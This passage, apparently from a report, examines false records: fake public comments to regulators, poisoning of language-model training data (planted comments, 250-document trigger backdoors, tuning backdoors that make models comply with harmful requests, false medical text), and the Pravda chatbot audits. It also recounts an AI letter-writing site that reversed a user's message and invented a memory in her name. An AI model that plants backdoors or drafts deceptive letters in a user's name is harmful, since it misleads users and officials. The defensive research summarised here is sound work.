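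Official records can replace some answers. Colombian families had to show identity cards and birth certificates, which made it harder to invent children. But the poorest applicants are often the least likely to have papers, and an office that treats a missing document as a lie will refuse honest people. The office could accept other proof of the same fact, such as a visit or a letter from a clinic.

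Adding questions doesn't always help either. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites research that found extra poverty indicators can make targeting worse when officials are corrupt, because they make it harder for others to verify who is eligible. A short list of things a second visitor could confirm may work better than a long one that fits the training data slightly better. Before adopting a question, the office could pay a few volunteers to look for easy ways to change the answer, as the Kenyan researchers did in focus groups.

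## Reading public comments that may be fake

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it has to publish the proposal and let the public comment. Officials must consider the relevant points and explain the final rule. Courts expect them to have answered any comment that raised a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies and advises on agency procedure. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in government, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require officials to weigh how many comments each side sent. One engineer who shows that a required valve freezes in winter can therefore matter more than 10,000 people who write only that they dislike the rule.

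Decision-makers still see the numbers. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) gives the percentage of respondents who agreed with each proposal, and members of an elected board may treat a full inbox as a sign of what voters want.

### Software that groups and summarises comments

Some US agencies use de-duplication software, which groups identical or nearly identical comments so that an official can read one copy of a letter instead of thousands. In the UK vaping consultation, a topic model sorted individuals' written answers into groups. At least two officials then decided each group's theme by looking at its typical words and some sample quotes.

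The UK government has since built Consult, an AI tool that suggests themes for each question, lets officials edit them, and then assigns every response to one or more themes. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though officials would still check the themes and the sorting.

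Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at assigning responses to themes. They measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. If a reviewer and the software each attach 100 theme labels and 76 of them match, F1 is 0.76, which was Consult's score in Scotland. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports scores of 0.79 and 0.82 on a later consultation about water, compared with 0.74 between two human reviewers. Digital Government Hub's summary of the Scottish work, also titled *Consult Evaluation*, adds that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes.

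None of these results measures resistance to fake submissions. If 500 invented people complain about cost, a reviewer and the software will both file their comments under cost, and the F1 score will be high. Extra checks on the sorting don't detect fake comments either. For the Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax*, three models voted on each response's themes and staff reviewed the results repeatedly, but this only catches comments filed under the wrong theme. A department could test a tool cheaply by adding made-up comments to an old consultation, then checking whether the tool flags them and how much they change the ranking of themes.

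### The net-neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. Four years later the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

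| Who produced them | Fake comments | Side | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people's, copied from existing lists |
| A 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal | Many with addresses outside the US |

The industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Its campaign relied on firms that collect and sell people's contact details. One claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to lend their names. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, investigators found that none of these people had agreed to do so. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. Three other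 firms, responsible for 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. The student used automated software, according to The Daily Beast's *NY AG Letitia James Says FCC Got 22 Million Comments*.

The two sides' fake comments partly cancelled out, but they still far outnumbered all the others. About 42% of all comments would have opposed repeal if the roughly 4 million remaining commenters had all wanted it, and about 61% if none of them had. The total was therefore very weak evidence of what genuine commenters thought.

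The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. In letters to senators the next month, its chairman, Ajit Pai, wrote that the agency doesn't decide by tallying comments, had never verified commenters' identities, and had not relied on comments that merely stated a position (Federal Communications Commission, 2018). When people complained that someone had used their name, the agency invited them to correct the record themselves by filing a statement.

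Pai was defending his own decision, but his account of the legal reasoning is plausible, since millions of one-line opinions would have added little to a 200-page order. The volume of comments may still have had a political effect. The industry's internal documents described the aim of the comments as giving him "volume and intellectual cover".

### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In the best-known recent case, Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. Agenda items there usually attract a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the comments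 to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" campaigning platform.

The district's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their message and three knew nothing about it. With so few replies, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the respondents were typical. CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written these letters and that people might have forgotten sending them. The company said it had contacted more than half a million people, so replies from one in 25 would have been enough to produce 20,000 genuine messages. The district said it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion.

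The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) nevertheless calls all the emailed comments fake and suggests that they swayed the vote. Agency insiders also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it. However, the campaign's organiser said that almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and one board member who voted no cited the cost to households.

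The same article describes a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. An industry group sent dozens of comments on clean-air rules through another platform, Speak4, and ten of the named residents said they had not sent them. Ten denials among dozens of comments are much stronger evidence of stolen names than three among 20,000, but they don't show that AI wrote the comments.

In spring 2026 the US Labor Department received more than 12,000 comments supporting a plan to open retirement accounts to private equity and cryptocurrency. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the comments followed five templates, which can be sent without AI, and arrived in nearly equal daily batches for a week. At least two of the supposed authors were dead, and a living one said the comment did not reflect his views. Nearly all of the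 30,000 opposing comments gave a city, state or email address, but none of the supporting ones did.

AI clearly did write the text in one case, which concerned a lawsuit rather than a proposed rule. In August 2026 an archival producer visited a website that offered to help people write to California's attorney general about a film-studio merger. She typed a short message thanking him for working to block it. As she recounts in The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, the site returned a draft in her name that included an invented memory of being out of work and urged the attorney general to drop his opposition. The site let her read the letter before sending it, and she didn't send it, though someone in a hurry might have.

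The largest health case dates from 2023, but researchers didn't publish a study of it until October 2026. The UK vaping consultation received 118,756 responses, and the health department removed 90,835 that it attributed to bots. Many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses, and the data didn't match the path a person would take through the form. Of the remaining respondents, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. With the removed responses included, support would have been at most about 19%.

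TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı*, a Turkish report on the study, says the responses consisted entirely of multiple-choice answers, which a simple script can produce. News reports nevertheless called the senders AI bots. The researchers couldn't identify who sent the responses. They also couldn't independently check the department's classification, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

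### Four kinds of similar comment

The official needs to know who sent the comments, but a duplicate detector only compares their wording. Similar comments may be copied letters from real supporters, paraphrases made with software, or comments submitted under the names of invented people or people whose names were stolen.

| Kind | Does the named person exist? | Did they agree to the comment? | What happens if an official contacts them |
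|---|---|---|---|
| Copied letter | Yes | Yes | They confirm it |
| Software paraphrase | Usually | Perhaps, if they read it | They confirm the view, but may not recognise the argument |
| Stolen name | Yes, or did until recently | No | They or their family deny it |
| Invented person | No | Nobody could | Nobody real answers |

A copied letter still states what its sender thinks, so it is not a false record. An advocacy group may write it because its members have no time to write their own. Officials can still decide not to count copies separately. The Consultation Institute describes a Scottish consultation on assisted dying that received 3,352 near-identical emails through one campaign group's address and left them out of its figures. Leaving them out is defensible if the report mentions them, as this one did.

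Paraphrasing can be combined with any of the others. A real supporter may ask a chatbot to improve her letter, and a fraudster may use the same chatbot to write 10,000 versions under stolen names. The problem is older than chatbots. The Technology Policy Institute found that form letters were harder to identify in the FCC's 2017 proceeding than in its 2014 one.

Contacting the people named on comments is the best way to tell the different kinds apart, but a lack of reply doesn't show that a person was invented, because most busy supporters won't answer either. Arrival times and shared internet addresses can also help, as they do with coordinated social-media accounts, but a campaign group that sends its members' genuine letters in one batch produces similar patterns.

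### When 600 against 400 becomes 600 against 900

Suppose an air-quality agency receives 1,000 genuine comments on a proposed rule, 600 for it and 400 against. If someone adds 500 fake comments against it, the count becomes 600 for and 900 against, and apparent support falls from 60% to 40%.

Removing duplicates may make this distortion worse. If 300 of the 600 supporters sent the same letter and software worded each fake comment differently, a program that merges copies would remove 299 genuine comments and no fakes. That would leave 301 comments for the rule and 900 against, so support would appear to be 25%.

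The official could instead list the distinct arguments. If the genuine comments contain ten and the fakes only repeat some of them, the list stays the same. If the fakes add an eleventh, such as a claim that the rule would double the price of a water heater, she can check it. Ranking the arguments by frequency would let the fakes distort the list again. Suppose 400 supporters mention asthma, while 150 genuine opponents and all 500 fakes mention cost. The fakes would raise cost to 650 mentions and move it above asthma.

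Neither method shows what residents in general think. To find out, the agency needs to survey a random sample of residents and check that the people selected are the ones who answered. If 52% of all residents support the rule, a sample of 400 would probably put support between 47% and 57%, however many fake comments arrive.

| What the official looks at | Without the fakes | With the fakes | What she learns |
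|---|---|---|---|
| Count of comments | 600 for, 400 against | 600 for, 900 against | How many messages each side sent |
| List of distinct arguments | 10 arguments | The same 10, perhaps with a few more to check | What might be wrong with the rule, or right about it |
| Random sample of 400 residents | 52% for, give or take 5 points | The same | Roughly how many residents support it |

The sample gives neither 60% nor 40%, because the genuine commenters cared enough to write and so were not typical residents. At the prices quoted earlier for random samples, 400 responses would cost at least $20,000, and many respondents would know nothing about furnaces.

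Checking a sample of the comments takes less work but is less precise. If the agency contacts 150 of the 1,500 commenters, about 100 will be genuine. If a fifth of those reply, it will hear from about 12 supporters and 8 opponents. That suggests the right majority, but with a margin of error of about 21 points.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether a false count of comments matters. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm about fake comments "over-wrought" and says it rests on a misunderstanding of what comments are for. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass expressions of opinion more seriously. If the essay is right, fake comments are a bigger threat, and agencies have more reason to measure opinion by surveying a random sample instead of counting comments.

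Relying on arguments also has a weakness, because software could generate hundreds of different objections, and officials would have to answer each one that raises a significant issue. They would waste time on bad arguments and might miss good ones.

### Identity checks and who they keep out

The mildest check is a test such as reCAPTCHA. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends it for agencies that run their own comment sites, but it doesn't establish who the commenter is. Requiring an identity document would stop most comments from invented people and many under stolen names, but, as with survey panels, it would not show who wrote the text.

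It would also keep out some of the people officials most need to hear from. A worker who knows her employer ignores a safety rule may comment only if her name stays secret. Undocumented immigrants would have good reason not to comment on the Census Bureau's 2026 proposal to exclude them from the population figures used to divide seats in Congress if they had to identify themselves. In *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, Free Press warns agencies not to treat genuine mass comments like fraudulent ones, and says that allowing such participation matters especially to communities of color.

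Suppose an identity check in the earlier example stops all 500 fakes but also deters a quarter of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents. The count becomes 450 to 360, or 56% support, much closer to the 60% among all genuine comments than the 40% measured without the check. But the agency has lost 190 genuine comments, and one of them may have been the only report of a freezing valve. An agency that uses comments only to collect arguments therefore gains little from checking everyone. It can instead check identity when a comment's credibility depends on who wrote it, for instance when someone claims to have treated patients harmed by a product.

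An agency that wants to publish a count could let people verify their identities voluntarily and confidentially, then report verified and unverified comments separately. It should also make stolen names easier to find and remove. The Conference recommends letting people ask the agency to remove or anonymize a comment filed in their name, even after the deadline. People first have to discover the comment, so Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets Southern Californians search for their names among the air-quality comments.

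The UK health department used technical records to find its 90,835 false responses, without asking anyone for identification. An agency can keep such records private and delete them after the check. But a more careful campaign would leave fewer traces, and a local council with no specialist staff might have missed even this one.

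## Using language models that learn from public text

Several of the systems described so far rely on a language model that another organisation trained. Salathé and Mohanty used one to sort posts about health, and UK government departments use one to sort public comments. Someone who builds on such a model can carefully screen the posts and survey answers she collects and still get wrong results, because the model may have learned from false text elsewhere, and she usually can't find out what text it learned from.

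### Training data and retrieved pages

During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on a much smaller set of example requests and good answers. When someone asks a question, many chatbots also search the web and base their answer on the pages they find, a step called retrieval.

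False text can get in through the training data or through retrieved pages, and the remedies differ.

| | Training data | Retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|
| When false text can take effect | When the next model comes out, often months later | Within hours |
| Who can remove it | The developer of the model | Anyone who controls the search step |
| Main remedy | Filter the text before training; train further or start again afterwards | Block the source, or require better ones |
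| What a user can inspect | Usually nothing | The pages behind the answer, if the system lists them |

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that a developer can block an offending site during retrieval, but that once false text has shaped the parameters, the only fix is a full and very expensive retraining. This is slightly overstated, because further training on clean text has weakened planted behaviour in experiments. But such training may not remove the behaviour completely, and Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, considers methods for making a finished model forget specific content immature and costly.

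A builder can often tell where a false answer came from by asking the same question with web search on and off. If the false answer appears only with search on, a retrieved page is the likely cause. If it appears either way, it may come from the training data or have no source at all. Repeating the question helps distinguish these two cases, since made-up details tend to change from one attempt to the next.

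### How many planted comments would reach the training data

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data mostly looked at a few well-known sources such as Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the comments below articles and blog posts, which strangers can post on many sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them.

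The researchers worked on saved copies of pages to avoid tampering with real sites. They replaced genuine comments with planted ones, then put the pages through the steps that produce Dolma 3, a public collection of training text. A program first extracts the plain text from each page. Simple rules then reject pages with problems such as being too short or too repetitive. Further filters reject pages that aren't in English or that score poorly for quality. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 typical pages.

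| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 10,000 |
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the overall figure is about 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Most of the loss occurs because few pages have comments. On pages that do, a planted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data.

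The filters did little to single out the planted text. They passed 5.5% of altered pages and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The researchers tried rewording comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but this didn't significantly help.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents in a training collection. The 0.13% figure also assumes that somebody plants a comment on every page that has comments. It is an estimate of how far planted comments could reach, and nobody has shown that they have reached that far.

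Real sites would probably stop many of these comments. The simulation left out moderators and spam filters. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the other 77% kept the comments out, the overall figure would fall from 0.13% to 0.03%. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently, and they rarely publish how.

Developers could remove comments when they extract a page's text, or apply stricter filters to comments than to the article. Removing all comments would be simple, but it would discard patients' accounts of side effects and readers' corrections of mistakes. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier.

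### What planted comments did to small models

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added short texts to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For models trained without the planted text, this happened between 51% and 57% of the time. The next table gives the increase with the planted text, in percentage points, for three of the five model sizes.

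| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect was large, and in the biggest model a hundredth of the planted text was enough to produce more than half of the effect. Tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, a 2.6-point effect means that the answers to about one or two of the 60 test questions changed, which could easily be chance. The tuning examples contained nothing about the companies, so the effect faded without anyone trying to correct it.

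This is somewhat reassuring for someone who uses a tuned commercial model, but the tested models are tiny by current standards, and the test compared the likelihood of two sentences instead of asking the models for advice. Some builders also use untuned models, which had the strongest bias, for instance as a starting point for a program that sorts posts.

The percentages in the table are shares of all training text, so they aren't comparable with the 0.13% of pages. A planted comment averaged 37.5 words, which is 5% of the text on a 750-word page, so planted comments would have to appear on 2% of such pages to make up 0.1% of all the text.

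### What 250 documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that very few planted documents can be enough to create one kind of backdoor, in which a model behaves normally until it meets a trigger phrase and then produces gibberish. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on a dataset that contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document had ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish.

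The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would give some protection.

The team also taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true of the much smaller datasets used for tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Using 100 times as much clean data made little difference. A large number of genuine posts may therefore not protect a model tuned on public posts.

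DFRLab summarises this research as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of even very large models, but omits that the models answered normally unless the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues write that they tested a narrow range of behaviours and did not establish whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic tuning. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

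Planting a false belief in a model is probably harder than planting a backdoor. A backdoor's invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so no genuine document trains the model to respond to it differently. But thousands of pages contradict a claim like "flu vaccines cause infertility". The claim also has to affect the model's answers to questions worded in many ways, while a backdoor only has to work for one phrase.

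The company experiments give a rough idea of how much planted text is needed to influence a model. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens. That dose, equal to roughly 10,000 texts the length of a planted comment, raised the model's preference by 11.2 points before tuning. The 250 backdoor documents were much longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, but totaled only 420,000 tokens.

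The number of planted texts seems to affect preferences too, though less clearly. A model with 150 million parameters received a similar amount of planted text, about 600,000 tokens, mixed with a ninth as much clean text, and its preference rose by 16.0 points. More clean text may therefore dilute a planted preference somewhat, although the two models also differed in size. All of these models started almost evenly split between the companies, and planting a belief that contradicts most of the training data could take far more text.

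Graf and colleagues nevertheless use the 250-document threshold to estimate that someone would have to try to post comments on between 100,000 and a million pages to poison a model. But 250 short comments contain only about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments, and nobody has tested whether they would be enough. Backdoors and false claims also respond differently to cleaning. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. In one test, about 1% of the gibberish survived this rewriting, but 65% of the planted claims about companies did. Filters that look for unusual text would have the same weakness, because false claims can be written in fluent English.

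### False medical text

Planted beliefs could do the most direct harm in medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, describes an attack that Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated in a *Nature Medicine* study. They inserted false medical information into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, the risk of medical harm rose significantly when as little as 0.001% of the training data, or about one word in 100,000, was false.

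Standard medical benchmarks did not identify the poisoned models, which performed as well as clean ones according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. If the false text covers only a few subjects, an overall score can hide the resulting errors, as it did with the welfare model that turned down every minority household.

The lowest dose in the company experiments was also 0.001%, and it shifted the largest tuned model by only about 2 points. The studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A hospital should test the tuned model that its doctors will use, because results from an earlier stage of training may not apply to it.

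As a defence, the team proposes checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a "treats" link from metformin to type 2 diabetes. A program can pick out the medical claims in an answer and look for each one in the graph. HealthManagement describes this as a way to verify a model's output independently. The check works whether a false claim came from training or from a web page.

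This kind of check is limited by what the graph contains. It could flag a correct statement about a drug too new to be in the graph, and it could pass an answer that states true facts but omits a dangerous side effect. Statements of degree are also hard to store as links, so the check might not distinguish "this vaccine often causes fever" from "this vaccine rarely causes fever."

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 planted samples can compromise medical AI systems, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. That range combines different kinds of model and attack, and 100 documents were not enough in the gibberish experiments. The review also estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice the poisoning, but its eight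 attack scenarios are hypothetical, so this estimate doesn't come from observed cases.

Abtahi and colleagues recommend running several models from different companies and having a clinician review the cases where they disagree. They acknowledge that nobody has validated this approach or worked out what it would cost. Disagreement could well expose a problem with one company's model, but if all the companies trained on the same public web pages, their models might agree on a false claim.

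### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim about false text in chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of some 150 pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited ten chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 48.2% of answers debunked the claim and 18.2% were inconclusive.

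*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. In their own audit in April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The researchers attribute the citations mainly to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little.

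The citations do follow that pattern.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 broad questions | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| 5 questions from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 narrow questions | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The mix of questions can't fully explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%. The two audits also covered different chatbots and may have used different wording or scoring. NewsGuard's report may have helped fill the void, since journalists wrote about the false claims and chatbots could then find those articles. Months later UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal retest in which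 ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

The data-void explanation fits the Pravda citations better than it fits the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda, while Copilot made 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Only four answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim. The other 17 false answers may have come from different websites, training data or guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues think guesswork probably isn't the main cause, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions, but they didn't test it separately.

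Data voids and deliberate flooding can also work together. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda mass-translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But a network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 would have covered many obscure topics without targeting them. Ridl argues that the two audits are compatible, because propaganda does best on subjects that few others cover. Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to voids and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots.

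For someone building a local forecast, the intention behind false text matters less than how few pages cover the topic. A question about flu in one district this week is likely to fall into a data void, since there may be only a handful of pages to find. The same is true of a question about a minor election, which may be why Wedgewood's invented polls turned up in chatbot answers. A low average error rate across well-covered topics is weak evidence of accuracy on questions like these.

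Both audits tested chatbots that can search the web, so they provide little evidence about training data. DFRLab looked at training data separately and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, so even if all of these pages were in one crawl, they would make up only about 0.002% of it.

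A text can be in the archive without a model having learned it. DFRLab gave a large model from Meta the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The archive had saved that article at least 17 times. Yet the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda this way because the model's training text ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. A model that can reproduce an article might also still answer that its claims are false when someone asks about them.

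DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, especially in languages other than English, where there is less genuine text to offset them. The greater risk in those languages is plausible, and Graf and colleagues share the concern. But DFRLab's certainty is hard to justify from a test that included no Pravda text.

### Checking the sources behind an answer

A builder can ask a model's developer how it filters web text and can test the model on her own subject, but she can do little else about the training data. She has much more control over what the system retrieves. The safest option is to let it search only sources she has approved, such as a national health agency and the local hospitals. This suits questions about drug doses, where a few authorities publish the answer. It works less well for early signs of an outbreak, which may first appear on the website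 of a clinic she has not approved.

Blocking known bad sites is less restrictive but easier to get around, because false claims spread to other sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The same stories are therefore usually available elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia articles that link to the network, and a filter for Pravda's own addresses would let those articles through.

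It therefore helps to count a claim's original sources instead of the pages that repeat it. Suppose a health department's system looks for reports of contaminated water and finds six pages. Five say the water is unsafe, and all of them copied one anonymous post. The sixth gives the water company's test results. A page count would favor the warning five to one, but there are only two original sources, and the department can phone only the company. The company has an interest in saying its water is clean, so the department might also ask the laboratory that ran the tests.

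Someone should also open the cited pages, because Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers. A chatbot can also make an unreliable source seem more credible than it is. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which could lead a hurried reader to conclude that the facts were in dispute. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

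When a search finds too little, the system should report that instead of answering. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines attach a warning to such searches and pass that warning on to chatbots. A builder can set a similar rule, such as requiring two independent sources before a claim can affect a forecast. A person should review claims that have only one source, because the first report of a real outbreak will also have only one.

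Finally, the system should save a copy of every page it used, with the date and the answer it used the page for, because pages change or disappear. If a source turns out to be false, the builder can then find every answer that relied on it and rerun those questions without it.

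## Training so that false records count for less

Screening rarely catches every false record, so model builders also need training methods that limit the harm from those that remain. The simplest methods require only knowing who wrote each record. Others involve inspecting a model's internal features or training dozens of models. Each method relies on an assumption about the false records, and someone who knows the method can try to violate it.

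### Capping the weight of each account

A record's weight is how much it counts when a program fits a model. Suppose 900 people have each written two posts about flu and one account has written 200, which is 10% of the 2,000 posts. If the builder limits every account to a total weight of 2, each of the 200 posts counts as a hundredth of a post, and the account's share of the total weight falls to about 0.1%. By the bias formula, the most that false posts from this account could move an average falls from 10 percentage points to about 0.1.

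The cap works only if one person can't easily get many accounts. If the same person spreads the 200 posts over 100 accounts, every account stays within the limit and the share is still 10%. The builder can also cap each cluster of accounts that seem to act together, but parents sharing a school's flu notice can form a cluster too. One compromise is to let a cluster's weight grow more slowly than its membership, so that 100 linked accounts count as ten.

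The cap on influence should apply to whoever could have falsified the records. In Colombia, 45,000 suspicious poverty records named the same supervisor, so a cap per supervisor would have reduced their influence where a cap per household would not.

Survey weights need a cap as well. Someone who claims to belong to an underrepresented group may count as eight people. Lowering the maximum weight to three reduces the damage from a false claim, but leaves genuine members of that group underrepresented. Capping prolific accounts probably reduces accuracy less, because a person's fiftieth post about the same illness adds little to the first few.

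### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose ten households report their monthly spending on medicine. Eight answer truthfully with $18, $20, $21, $22, $24, $25, $26 and $28, which average $23. The other two give false answers. The table compares four estimates when the false answers are wildly wrong and when they are only slightly too high.

| Estimate | False answers of $200 and $300 | Two false answers of $30 |
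|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | $68.40 | $24.40 |
| Mean without the lowest and highest answer | $45.75 | $24.50 |
| Mean without the two lowest and two highest | $24.33 | $24.33 |
| Median | $24.50 | $24.50 |

Trimming one answer from each end leaves one of the wild answers in, so the builder needs an upper limit on the number of false records. Trimming two from each end works much better, but the result is still above $23 because the trimming also removes the two lowest answers, which are genuine.

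Trimming hardly helps against the slightly high answers. A trimmed mean or a median limits how far false answers can move the result, but it doesn't identify which answers are false. Trimming can also remove the people a health department most needs to know about, such as a household that really does spend $300 a month on cancer drugs.

For fitted models, the Huber method does something similar by counting large errors less heavily than least squares does. It offers little protection against the bad leverage points described earlier, because they can pull the line towards themselves.

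### Removing records by their error or influence

In the simplified clinic forecast from earlier, one false day out of ten lowered the fitted slope from 2 to 0.06.

One remedy is to remove the records that the model fits worst. TRIM, which Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues proposed alongside their warfarin attacks, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the records with the smallest errors for the next fit. If a program like this starts with all ten days, the day with the largest error is a genuine one with nine posts. The program drops that day, refits the line, and chooses the same day to drop again, so the false record stays in the data.

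Starting from many random pairs of days avoids this. Four in five pairs leave out the false day, and any of those pairs gives the correct line, which misses the false day by 90 visits. The program then drops that day and ends with no error, so it can select this solution as the best.

Another remedy is to measure each record's influence by removing it and seeing how much the model changes. Removing the false day moves the slope from 0.06 to 2, while removing any genuine day changes it by less than 0.05. But with two identical false days, removing either one moves the slope only from 0.04 to 0.06, less than removing the quietest genuine day does. The builder has to remove both together to see their effect, so she should also test the influence of whole accounts and clusters.

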